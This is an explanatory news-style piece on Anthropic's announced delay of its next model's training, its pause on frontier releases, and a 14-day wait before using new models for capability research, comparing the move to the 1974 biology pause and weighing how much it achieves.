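On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. According to Enterprise DNA, OpenAI had earlier paused parts of its Astra model after tests raised concerns that it could attack unknown software flaws without help.

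Scientists paused in much the same way in 1974 while continuing other research. But Berg's committee asked every laboratory in the world to pause, while Amodei could bind only his own company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Rivals are continuing their work, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Amodei can also end the pause whenever he likes, and a company has a strong reason to end a pause if it expects to lose customers by waiting.

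The 14-day wait may prove more useful than the delay in training, because other developers could copy it and an auditor could check it. The White House Accord does not call for either step.
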